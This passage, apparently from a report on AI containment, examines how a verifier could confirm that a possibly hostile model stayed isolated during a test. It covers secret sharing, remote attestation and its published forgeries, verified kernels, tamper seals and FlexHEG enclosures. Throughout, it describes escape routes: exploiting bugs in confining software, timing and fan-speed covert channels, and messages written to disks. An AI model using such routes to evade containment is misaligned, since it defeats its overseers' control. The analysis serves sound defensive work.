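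The amount of data is probably a bigger obstacle than the delay. A share in Terrisse's number system takes two bits, so a link that carries 100 gigabits per second could serve at most 50 billion AND gates per second. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers bit by bit takes roughly 500 AND gates, so the link could support about 100 million multiplications per second, while a single modern AI chip does hundreds of trillions. Ben-Or and colleagues' version can multiply large numbers in one step, which saves a lot of traffic. Even so, a factor of three measured inside one computer is a poor guide to the speed of an AI model split across three buildings.

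### Three machines in the test case

If the operator in the test case runs all three machines, it can secretly combine the shares, and the verifier must again rely on the operator's word. The split would still protect an honest operator from some mistakes. If someone accidentally connected one of the machines to the internet, the model could send only random numbers through it.

Even if the verifier ran one of the three machines itself, the other two would still hold enough shares to recover the model. To rule out collusion, the verifier would have to run two of the three, or more than half of any larger number. It could then reconstruct the model, so the model's owner would have to trust the verifier. The limit that Ben-Or and colleagues proved means that no protocol of this kind can avoid this problem.

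The most promising arrangement is probably to give one machine to each of three parties that distrust one another, such as rival states. Shamir thought secret sharing was ideally suited to groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Each state would know it had kept its own share private, but would have to trust the other two not to collude. With five machines and a threshold of three, at least three states would have to collude, but the computation would require more messages.

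That belief is assurance, even though the rest of the argument is a theorem. The states could also collude later. One machine's shares will never reveal the program, however much mathematics advances, but two states that kept their shares could combine them ten years after the run. The verifier would need to know that the shares no longer existed anywhere and, as with homomorphic encryption, that nobody had kept a readable copy of the model from before the split.

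Splitting a computation can also make other kinds of verification harder. While working on the quantum scheme, Terrisse worried that a fast way to hide programs would let people train a superintelligence on rented cloud computers without the owners noticing, and offered to stop the research if most people thought it did more harm than good.

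## Remote attestation: a chip's signed report of the software it runs

Homomorphic encryption and secret sharing avoid giving any one computer a readable copy of the program, but they require a lot of extra computing or communication. Many modern processors offer a faster alternative. They run the program in readable form inside a trusted execution environment, a region that the chip shields from the rest of the machine, and they can sign a report of which software started there. Producing and checking this report is called remote attestation. It takes little time, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

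### How a chip shields a program

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor controls which software can reach certain parts of the main memory, and many designs also encrypt those parts. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the data is encrypted before it goes to memory, and the chip decrypts it only when a computation needs it. Someone who copied the memory should therefore get only scrambled data.

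The main products for servers are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor lets several virtual machines share one physical machine, and without the chip's protection it could read everything inside them.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the aim as shrinking the trusted computing base to the hardware and the software inside the shielded region. This excludes the cloud company's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, which suits a customer like the hospital that rented a server.

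Leaving software out of the trusted computing base is less helpful for containment, because that software usually runs the network connection. If a model inside the region can pass a message to the hypervisor, the hypervisor can send it anywhere. The software that confines the model must therefore be inside the region too, or the verifier needs a second report that covers the host.

### The steps of attestation

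IETF's *RFC 9334*, a document from one of the internet's main standards bodies, defines three roles:

- The Attester is the machine. It produces information about itself, called Evidence.
- The Verifier judges the Evidence against a policy and issues Attestation Results.
- The Relying Party uses those results to decide whether to trust the machine. For example, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state.

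In the test case, the cluster is the Attester, and the outside party can take both other roles. Commercial customers can have the chip's maker act as the Verifier.

The Evidence comes from a register, a small store that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only update it by the rule

new = H(old, H(component)),

where H is a hash function, "old" is the register's present value and "component" is the next piece of software. The whole procedure has five steps:

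1. The machine restarts, which sets the register to zero.
2. Each component is hashed before it runs. The component already running does this, updates the register with the hash, and only then starts the new one.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the register's value with a reference value, which is the value that the approved software should produce.

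In a toy version, every hash is a two-digit number. The chip updates the register by multiplying the old value by 7, adding the component's hash, and keeping the last two digits.

| Component | Its hash | Register afterwards | Register if someone altered the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| (restart) | | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Operating system | 52 (53 if altered) | 11 | 12 |
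| Program that runs the model | 18 | 95 | 2 |

The reference value is 95, so the verifier would reject the machine with the altered operating system. The order matters too, since loading the operating system before the firmware would give 25. The altered operating system can't hide its presence, because the firmware updated the register before the operating system ran.

With these toy numbers, though, it could cheat by reporting an imaginary fourth component with the hash 81, which would change the register from 2 back to 95. With a real 256-bit hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a component.

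If the nonce is 4071, the chip signs "95, 4071". A report saved from last month would contain a different nonce, so the operator can't reuse it. In a closed cluster, someone has to carry the nonce in and the signed report out.

In this example, no earlier component checks the firmware, so the firmware is the root of trust. Bad firmware could hash the approved operating system, start a different one, and still leave the register at 95.

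### What a matching hash shows

Some computers keep the register in a separate security chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM), which can cover the machine's whole start-up. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, says this can confirm the expected hardware, firmware and core of the operating system. It can also expose a malicious driver with a valid signature, because the driver's hash would not match the expected one. A trusted execution environment usually measures only what goes into the shielded region.

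Somebody also has to maintain the list of acceptable values. One register may combine measurements of several components, and Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* notes that updating any of them changes the final value completely. If a company used four versions of the firmware, three of the start-up program and five of the operating system, a register covering all of them could have 60 legitimate values. Keeping the list current is a serious nuisance for a company with thousands of assorted servers, but a smaller problem in the test case, where the operator could install identical software on every machine and leave it unchanged for a week.

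A hash identifies a file but doesn't describe what the file does. To learn that, the verifier would have to study the source code and compile it independently. Even then, an altered compiler like Thompson's could add behavior that isn't in the source code.

### Attesting a processor and its GPUs together

Most of the computing for a large AI model happens on GPUs, so an attestation report on the CPU alone leaves out most of the work. A report on the GPU alone is not enough either. According to Intel's guide to GPU attestation (2026), a GPU needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU to form a complete trusted execution environment. The virtual machine manages the data going to and from the GPU. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

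Intel and Nvidia offer a combined check:

1. Software on the server collects separate evidence from the processor and from the Nvidia GPUs, and sends both to Intel's attestation service.
2. Intel checks the processor's evidence and forwards the rest to Nvidia's service.
3. Nvidia compares the GPU measurements with its own reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel checks Nvidia's signature and includes the result in its own signed statement.

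One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The result lists details for each GPU, such as the software versions and whether the nonce matched, and gives a single yes or no for the whole group.

Attestation of an Nvidia GPU depends on Nvidia, which made the GPU, supplied the reference values and ran the comparison, although Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic, unmodified and operating as intended. Intel's guide says Intel's service can run the comparison instead, using a local verifier, but that verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

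Matching hashes also can't show that a GPU is "operating as intended", because a GPU with genuine firmware will run a hostile model just as it runs a harmless one. The uses that Nvidia lists are training on personal data, running models on company secrets and protecting valuable models. All of these concern confidentiality rather than containment.

### From a valid report to an isolated program

Suppose the verifier in the test case receives a report with a valid signature, the right nonce and the right register value. To conclude that the program was isolated, the verifier needs five premises:

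1. Only a genuine chip holds the signing key.
2. The chip measured the software correctly.
3. The report came from the machine that ran the model.
4. The measured software confines the program.
5. Nobody interfered with the machine physically.

If each of the five premises were 90% likely to be true, and they were independent, there would be a 59% chance that all five were true. They aren't independent in practice, since someone who can open the machine might be able to make several of them false at once.

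The report shows which software started but doesn't record what left the machine. If the register holds 95 at the start of the week, it will normally still hold 95 at the end, whether or not the model copied itself to another machine in between. The report is relevant to isolation only because certain software lets nothing out as long as it works as designed. If the model found a bug in that software during the week and took control, the register would not necessarily change.

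A second report at the end of the week helps a little. A TPM's reports include a count of restarts, so comparing the two reports can show that nobody restarted the machine with different software in between. But the second report leaves the cluster after the model has run, so the verifier has to approve it as an extra output.

### Forged reports in 2025 and 2026

Sakurai explains that the chip's maker knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it, and issues a certificate to vouch for the key. A dishonest maker, or someone who had stolen the maker's secrets, could therefore sign a valid report for a machine that didn't exist.

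Outsiders have also managed to produce false reports. Researchers disclosed at least four cases between October 2025 and September 2026:

| Disclosed | Product whose reports they could forge | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Intel TDX | Physical access |
| April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software alone |
| 4 September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Software alone |
| 14 September 2026 | Intel TDX | Control of the server's software, brief physical access, and equipment costing under $200 |

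The October attack, TEE.fail, came from a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It also broke the confidentiality of AMD's product. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that it broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs too, because those depend on the processor's protected virtual machine. A weakness in just one of the two makers' products can therefore make a combined report fail.

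Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the April case. Tom's Hardware reported that the method worked every time and that it also let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines. XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only method less than five months later.

In the last case, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google could make an attacker-controlled virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The researchers called DDRop the first attack of its type to break the integrity, as well as the confidentiality, of a fully updated TDX system.

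### What the makers fixed and what they exclude

AMD fixed the flaw that ETH Zurich disclosed in April. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists the firmware updates for its server processors. AMD released these updates between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months before it published the bulletin. It rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10. The bulletin also gives the minimum version numbers that reports from updated machines should show, so a verifier can reject machines that lack the fix.

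Intel has also had to repair TDX, announcing firmware updates on 11 August for flaws that it rated as high severity (Intel, 2026). Makers can generally fix firmware weaknesses fairly quickly once they know about them, but the verifier still has to worry about unreported ones.

Intel and AMD, however, both say they don't promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the October research does not change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD does not plan any mitigation. Sakurai, who works for a confidential computing company, thinks it is unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust fix, because it would require hardware changes.

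AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it hasn't promised to protect against. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access and lies outside the product's threat model, the list of dangers it is meant to resist, but AMD released fixes as an additional precaution.

The exclusion is reasonable for most cloud customers, whose data is in a guarded building owned by a company with little reason to attack its own machines. But some descriptions of these products suggest stronger protection. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), an Intel post, says technologies like TDX aim to protect sensitive workloads even from "malicious insiders", which can only mean those who don't tamper with the hardware. RAND's guide repeats the company Vaultody's claim that hardware enclaves, another name for these shielded regions, are "tamper-proof against physical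 access". The findings of 2025 and 2026 contradict this claim for the main server products.

In the test case, the operator owns the building and has the machines for a week. The chip makers therefore don't claim to protect against the person the verifier worries about most. The $200 cost of the equipment would hardly deter an operator who wants to hide the escape of a valuable model.

### Which machine sent the report

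A valid report shows that some genuine chip started the approved software. Thousands of chips may run the same software, so the verifier also needs to know that the report came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

Many systems try to ensure this by combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. With all seven, a client could check a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. The affected products included Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and the Private Processing system that Meta built for WhatsApp.

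SoS-VO's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an abstract of a talk on the research, traces the problem to ambiguous ideas of a machine's identity. IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), a draft by the researchers, contains a formal proof that all seven methods are insecure. It proposes a mitigation but warns that checks made only during connection setup may never be enough.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes one suggested remedy, a system that ties the report to a single connection and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

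In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identification number, and the verifier checks that this number matches the one in the attestation evidence. This added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

These certificates help a customer who trusts a cloud company and wants to be sure that the company runs the machine. They are much less useful in the test case, because the organisation that manages the machines is the one under suspicion. Sakurai's method would be more useful if the verifier identified every processor during an inspection and then issued the certificates itself. It would then know which processors sent the reports, but the operator could still run a second copy of the model on a machine that the verifier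 hadn't certified.

### Software with a proof of isolation

Even when a report is true and comes from the right machine, its usefulness depends on how secure the identified software is. A standard operating system such as Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and a capable model may need to find only one serious bug to escape.

Some much smaller systems have mathematical proofs of correctness, checked step by step by a computer. The best known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. In 2009, Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires.

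Researchers added two proofs in 2013. One showed that the compiled kernel matches its source code, so the verifier no longer has to trust the compiler for this kernel. The other showed that seL4 can enforce a form of noninterference. If the partitions are set up correctly, programs in different partitions can't use storage that the kernel manages, including memory, to pass information that the policy forbids. This would rule out the shared disk block in the small example of noninterference if the kernel controlled the block.

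The proofs have important limits:

- They assume that the hardware behaves as its description says.
- They take some start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code on trust.
- The noninterference proof does not cover devices that write directly to memory.
- It does not cover timing. One program can affect how fast another runs, for example by filling a cache, a small fast memory that both of them use.

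Heiser's group later added features to seL4 to keep programs from affecting one another's timing, but found that the processors it tested did not give the operating system enough control to close every timing channel.

Amazon has also applied formal proofs to a commercial hypervisor. In December 2025, it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component for its newest servers. Amazon uses the proofs to show that this component keeps customers' virtual machines isolated from each other and from Amazon's staff.

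In June 2026, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* reported machine-checked proofs of the confidentiality and integrity guarantees of AMD's SEV platform. Researchers disclosed forged SEV-SNP attestation reports that April and again in September. The proofs can still be correct because they cover a description of the platform, and the real product can differ from that description. The guarantees also protect a virtual machine from its host, whereas containment requires protecting the host from the virtual machine.

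Such proofs have so far taken years of expert work, but AI could greatly reduce that work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system.

### Why timing is harder when the program is hostile

In April 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reported that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that the software inside the virtual machine can prevent this if its programmers follow Intel's advice on avoiding cache and timing leaks. AMD responded to similar research on SEV-SNP in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, calling the techniques out of scope.

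Intel's answer makes sense for confidential computing, where the program is written to protect its secrets, but it doesn't work for containment. A hostile model can't be relied on to follow advice about avoiding leaks, and may deliberately use a channel that an ordinary program would use only by accident. The confining software would have to impose a fixed pattern of activity on the model, because a trusted execution environment, unlike homomorphic encryption, does not do so automatically.

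### For whom attestation is still useful

Attestation is most convincing to someone who trusts the people with physical access to the machine. A cloud customer is in this position if the cloud company is honest and guards its data centre well, even though one of its programmers might be dishonest or its hypervisor might be compromised. The customer still depends on the chip's maker and on prompt firmware updates.

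Remote attestation can also help a company check its own machines. Wisehart observes that companies tend to keep trusting a machine once they have set it up, whatever has happened to it since. Attestation after a restart can reveal that someone has altered the software, as long as nobody has tampered extensively with the hardware.

An honest operator who fears the model is in a similar position. The model can't open the case, so the physical attacks matter much less. It would have to take control of the host before it could use one of the software-only methods. A small verified kernel would make that harder, and attestation would show that the machine had started the right kernel with the right settings. Attestation might have exposed the configuration error in Anthropic's security tests, but only if the measured software included the faulty setting. An error in a router outside the machine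 would not have changed the report.

Attestation is much less useful to a verifier who suspects the operator, because the operator can interfere with the hardware, choose which machines to present, and run another copy of the model elsewhere. If the verifier inspected the cluster beforehand and put the machines in tamper-evident enclosures, the report would be more credible, but mostly because of those precautions.

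Homomorphic encryption does not show that the operator ran the safety test. Attestation could also help here, since a report from the machine that was supposed to run the test would be some evidence that the right software had started there. A rival state would still have to trust the chip's maker, and a false report could make an untested model look safe.

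## Tamper-evident enclosures and seals

Intel and AMD do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, so a verifier who suspects the people in the building needs some other way to find out whether anyone opened the machines. Engineers use three similar terms for devices that protect against this:

- A *tamper-evident* device is built so that opening or altering it leaves a mark that an inspection can find.
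- A *tamper-resistant* device is built so that opening or altering it is hard, whether or not it leaves a mark.
- A *tamper-responding* device detects an attempt to open it and reacts, usually by erasing its secrets.

An envelope with a wax seal is tamper-evident even though it is easy to open, while a plain steel safe is tamper-resistant. In the test case, the verifier mainly needs evidence of tampering, because resistance alone gives little protection against an operator that has a week and can buy any tools it needs.

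### Four security levels and a commercial module

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices that store keys and compute with them. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarises the physical protection that each of its four levels requires:

| Level | What the module needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
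| 2 | Tamper-evident features, and a casing that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that immediately erases unprotected secrets if it detects tampering at a removable cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against faults that someone causes deliberately |

AMD says its chip makes many of the requirements easy to meet, but it leaves the coatings and enclosures to the companies that build products around the chip.

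The IBM 4770, a plug-in server card that holds keys for uses such as digital signatures and payments, is a commercial example of the highest level. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) gives it Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST scheduled all validations under that version to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Utimaco (2026), a German maker of security modules, announced in May that one of its product lines had reached Level 3 under the new version.

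IBM (2023) describes the 4770 as keeping its secrets "despite foreseeable physical or logical attacks". IBM is describing its own product, although an independent laboratory tested the card against the standard. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) found four devices on the market with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. But the makers reveal little about how the protections work, and Petrie and Aarne could not say how well the protections would withstand an attack by a state. An outsider who uses such a device therefore relies on assurances from the maker and a laboratory, and can check little for itself.

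### How a seal gives evidence about the past

Unlike an inspection alone, a seal lets the verifier draw a conclusion about the time between two visits:

1. The verifier closes the box with a seal that has some feature nobody can easily copy.
2. The verifier records the feature and takes the record away.
3. Everyone leaves the box alone.
4. The verifier returns and compares the feature with the record.

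If the two match, the original seal is still there. To conclude that nobody opened the box, the verifier must also believe that nobody could have removed the seal and put it back without leaving a mark, and that there is no other way into the box.

The best features of a seal are those that manufacturing produces by accident, such as the exact pattern of scratches in a piece of metal. Even the seal's maker can't reproduce them on purpose. This is an advantage over a signing key, which its maker may be able to copy perfectly.

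The more often a seal would reveal an opening, the more an intact seal should reassure the verifier. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator opened the box. If the seal would reveal nine out of ten openings, finding it intact lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would reveal only half of them, the chance is still 11%.

### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience with this method. It seals containers of nuclear material so that its inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit.

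One of its designs, the Cobra seal, uses a cable of many thin plastic fibres. The inspector threads the cable through the container's fastening and closes both ends in a small case, which cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light into one end, the other end shows a pattern of bright and dark points. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a photograph taken at the next visit.

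Electronic seals also use a loop of optical fibre, but they keep sending light through it and record the time of every interruption. Unlike passive seals, they can show when somebody broke them, but the inspector has to trust their electronics, their battery and the key that protects their records.

Seals have performed poorly in published tests. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found ways to defeat all of them, usually within minutes. Expensive seals were not reliably better. Johnston argued that seals are still useful, but that their effectiveness depends heavily on whether inspectors know exactly which signs of tampering to look for.

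Petrie and Aarne also mention reports that some older safeguards seals can be defeated, but they still expect that it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing. That is a sensible standard for detecting a huge secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. Containment needs a stricter one, because an operator who wants to let a model out needs to open only one box. If each opening independently has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, that operator has a 10% chance of escaping detection, compared with one in ten billion for an operator who has to open ten boxes.

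### Walls that generate a key

Someone usually has to inspect a seal in person, but an enclosure can be checked remotely if its walls generate the key it uses to sign messages. Such a wall is a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), an object whose tiny irregularities work as a fingerprint that nobody knows how to reproduce. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a mesh of conductors in the wall and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties.

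In a toy version, a circuit inside the box measures eight sections of the mesh in four pairs. For each pair, it writes 1 if the first section has the higher reading and 0 if the second does.

| Pair | Readings | Bit | Readings after damage to one section | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 and 47 | 1 | 40 and 47 | 0 |
| Second | 49 and 50 | 0 | 49 and 50 | 0 |
| Third | 51 and 46 | 1 | 51 and 46 | 1 |
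| Fourth | 48 and 53 | 0 | 48 and 53 | 0 |

The key was 1010, but the damaged wall produces 0010, so the box can no longer sign anything correctly. The second pair's readings are so close that a warm afternoon might reverse them. Real designs therefore have to correct small errors, but tolerating more error may let more damage go undetected.

If the box signs a fresh random number from the verifier, the verifier has evidence that the wall was intact when the circuit last measured it. Unlike active sensors, the wall needs no battery. But generating the key may take seconds. Petrie and Aarne consider this too slow for some attacks, so they would add sensors that react within milliseconds. The verifier also has to trust the circuit that reads the wall, since a malicious circuit could store a copy of the key and keep signing after someone opened the box.

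### Checking a closed room by radio

*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a whole room. Radio waves bounce off everything in a room, so the signal that reaches a receiver depends on where each object is. The researchers wanted to let one state check, without repeated visits or cameras, that another had not removed warheads from a bunker. They also mention data centres as a possible use.

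The method requires the verifier to visit once. The verifier installs two antennas and a set of movable mirrors, and then the room is closed. The verifier records the room's radio response to a large number of random mirror settings and keeps the list secret. After that, the verifier works remotely. It regularly sends the operator a setting from the list, and the operator has to set the mirrors, measure the response and return it within a short time. The verifier compares the answer with its record and never reuses that setting. It can also mix in settings that are not on its list, because the operator can't tell which answers the verifier can check.

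The researchers tested this in a steel container 6 metres long, with empty steel drums in place of warheads. It had 20 mirrors, each with 200 positions, and the equipment measured the signal at 100 frequencies. Over four weeks, repeating a mirror setting gave nearly the same response, while different settings gave clearly different ones. Moving one drum by about a millimetre shifted the response more than three standard deviations beyond its usual variation. Moving it 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing the drum.

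Three standard deviations is a threshold rather than a measured error rate. If the usual variation followed a bell curve, about one honest answer in 740 would cross the threshold by chance. A verifier that checked one answer a minute for a week would get about 14 false alarms, so it would have to look for repeated mismatches.

An operator who had altered the room would need to fake the answers. Tobisch and colleagues considered several ways to do this:

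- Measuring every setting in advance is hopeless. They estimate that there are at least 10¹⁸ distinguishable settings, and at 0.4 seconds each these would take about 15 billion years.
- Simulating the room would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within a few seconds, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest simulations on supercomputers could handle in 2023.
- Building an exact copy of the room is also very difficult, especially if the verifier brings in irregular objects such as balls of crumpled foil.
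- Training a neural network to predict the answers is the most realistic threat. Their best network failed against 16 to 20 mirrors after learning from a million measurements. By extrapolation, they estimate that it would succeed against 20 mirrors after about 11 million, which would take eight weeks to collect.

In the one week of the test case, the operator could collect only about 1.5 million measurements, roughly one seventh of what the attacker's network would need to learn from. That margin is narrow. The researchers assume that better networks will help the attacker only by a constant factor, but a factor of seven would be enough. The verifier could respond by adding mirrors.

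A working cluster is also much harder to monitor than a container of drums. Its moving fans disturb radio measurements, and nobody can replace a broken part inside without changing the fingerprint. The measurements are also an output, because a model that could control a fan's speed might be able to alter them slightly and so send a message to whoever reads them.

### The enclosure proposed for AI chips

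Three 2025 reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA propose putting AI chips in secure enclosures. The design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is meant to let AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips without revealing their secrets.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that would contain an AI chip, all its memory and a second, smaller chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor could monitor the AI chip, enforce rules on it and sign statements about what it did. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

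If sensors detected tampering, the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements. It could also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors and the response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could set them off remotely.

According to Petrie and Aarne, the sensors could measure the electrical properties of a mesh around the enclosure, radio reflections inside it, temperature, radiation and laser light. Each chip could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and inspectors would investigate any chip whose signal stopped.

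Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for a claim about the past, because it deters an operator who wants to avoid getting caught. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that also responds to tampering, since an operator who has decided to break an agreement openly will not mind leaving marks. The claim in the test case is about the past, so it needs only tamper evidence.

Cooling is one of several problems to solve before this design can become a working product. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the wall, and an intruder could also use any opening for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, or a closed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

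Repairing a chip requires reopening its enclosure, which ideally would never happen. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a given month, an enclosure with 72 chips would have a 52% chance of at least one failure that month. Designers could include spare chips or make each enclosure smaller, but smaller sizes would mean more enclosures to build and inspect.

As of April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use, which is part of the guarantee processor's job, but the enclosure was still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention another group's prototype that senses tampering through radio reflections, though its detection tests had used only metal probes. They estimated that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years and could lead to deployment within one to three years. They put the cost of the whole FlexHEG programme at $10 million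 to $100 million and wanted it ready by 2027. IBM and Utimaco sell modules with certified tamper-responding enclosures, but these hold equipment for handling keys rather than a rack of AI chips.

Even a finished enclosure might not satisfy rival states. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than other parts of the design, and suggests that states may have to develop new defences together. It also lists ways around the system that no enclosure can prevent, such as stockpiling ordinary chips.

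### Whether the sealed chip was honest when made

An intact seal shows only that the contents of an enclosure have not changed since it was closed. It does not reveal whether the chip inside already contained a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to its circuits. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places this risk mainly in the early stages of design and manufacturing, before a verifier would normally see the chip.

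*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. It also proposes neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing trade secrets. Governments also worry that their own chips could be compromised. According to the chip company Rambus, the US National Security Agency released two reports on 25 August 2026 about deliberate threats to custom chips during design and manufacturing.

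For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest three partial remedies:

- The designers could publish the design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.
- The designers could use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure is easier to inspect. They could also vary the arrangement of the circuits, so that someone who planted a Trojan in advance could not know where it would need to be.
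- Three manufacturers could each supply a processor. All three would run the same instructions, and the device would follow the majority.

Random scans work well against widespread tampering. If 1% of a very large batch had a Trojan, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected chip. If only one chip in a batch of 1,000 had a Trojan, the same sample would have a 30% chance of including it, and as with seals, one bad chip may be enough for a leak. In either case, the inspectors would still have to recognise the Trojan. If the inspection destroys the chips, they also have to infer the condition of the chips in the cluster from others in the batch.

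Using three manufacturers is more promising for a small processor than for AI chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. It also replaces trust in one maker with the assumption that no two makers have colluded, much like secret sharing between three machines.

### What can leave an intact box

Even with a perfect seal and a trustworthy chip, the verifier knows only that nobody opened the enclosure, and data can still enter and leave through its cables. According to IBM, the 4770 card sends and receives data through the connector that attaches it to its server, and separate serial ports carry status information. The card needs these connections to be useful, so data passing through them should not trigger the enclosure's tamper response.

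In 2001, for example, the Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton announced that they could extract keys from the IBM 4758, an earlier card with a top rating. They used a weakness in its software and did not have to break through the enclosure. IBM released corrected software the following year.

So an intact seal supports this much of an argument for isolation:

1. Nobody opened the box during the week.
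2. Therefore, the hardware and its connections inside the box are the ones the verifier inspected.
3. Therefore, anything that left the box went through a connection that already existed, or through the wall as heat, radio waves or the like.

The verifier still has to block or monitor those exits, but the seal makes this possible, because without it the operator could add a new exit as soon as the inspectors left.

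FlexHEG handles the data connections with an *interlock*, a component that all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through. The interlock can record the data, block it, or encrypt it so that only approved chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an Nvidia H100's fast link to neighbouring chips would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

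An interlock could let only the approved answer leave in readable form. But encryption doesn't hide when the chip sends data or how much it sends, so the interlock would also have to send data at fixed times and in fixed amounts.

### Sealing the cluster for a week

In the test case, the verifier's own people should inspect the cluster and attach seals they brought themselves, because an operator that supplied the seals could have kept duplicates. If several rival states are involved, each can attach its own seals, and the operator would have to defeat every seal.

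The verifier must visit at least twice, once to attach the seals before the model starts and once to check them after it stops. If the operator has to open something to connect a cable, the seals should still show a mark at the end of the week, even if the connection lasted only an hour and a random visit would almost certainly have missed it. Extra visits can still help. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a scenario in which one state inspects another's dismantling of warheads, either regularly or at random and short notice. Short-notice visits while the model runs would make it riskier for the operator to open a box and spend several days repairing the seal. They would also let the verifier find out sooner that something had gone wrong, which matters if a dangerous model might already have escaped.

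The verifier also has to decide what to seal. A separate seal on each of 1,000 machines would show which one somebody had opened. But if each seal had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the cluster would have a 63% chance of at least one. Both sides should agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm, because a rival state could dismiss a real break as another false alarm. Sealing the door of the room requires far fewer seals, but nobody could go in for the week, so any machine that failed would have to stay off.

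At the end of the week, before any disk leaves the building, the verifier should watch the operator destroy the cluster's disks and cut power to the machines for long enough to clear their memory. The model may have written messages to the disks, and anyone who removed the seals and took a disk away would carry those messages out. If the machines encrypted everything they stored with keys kept in tamper-responding enclosures, erasing those keys would make the disks unreadable, although the verifier would then be relying on the enclosures' makers and on a computational assumption.

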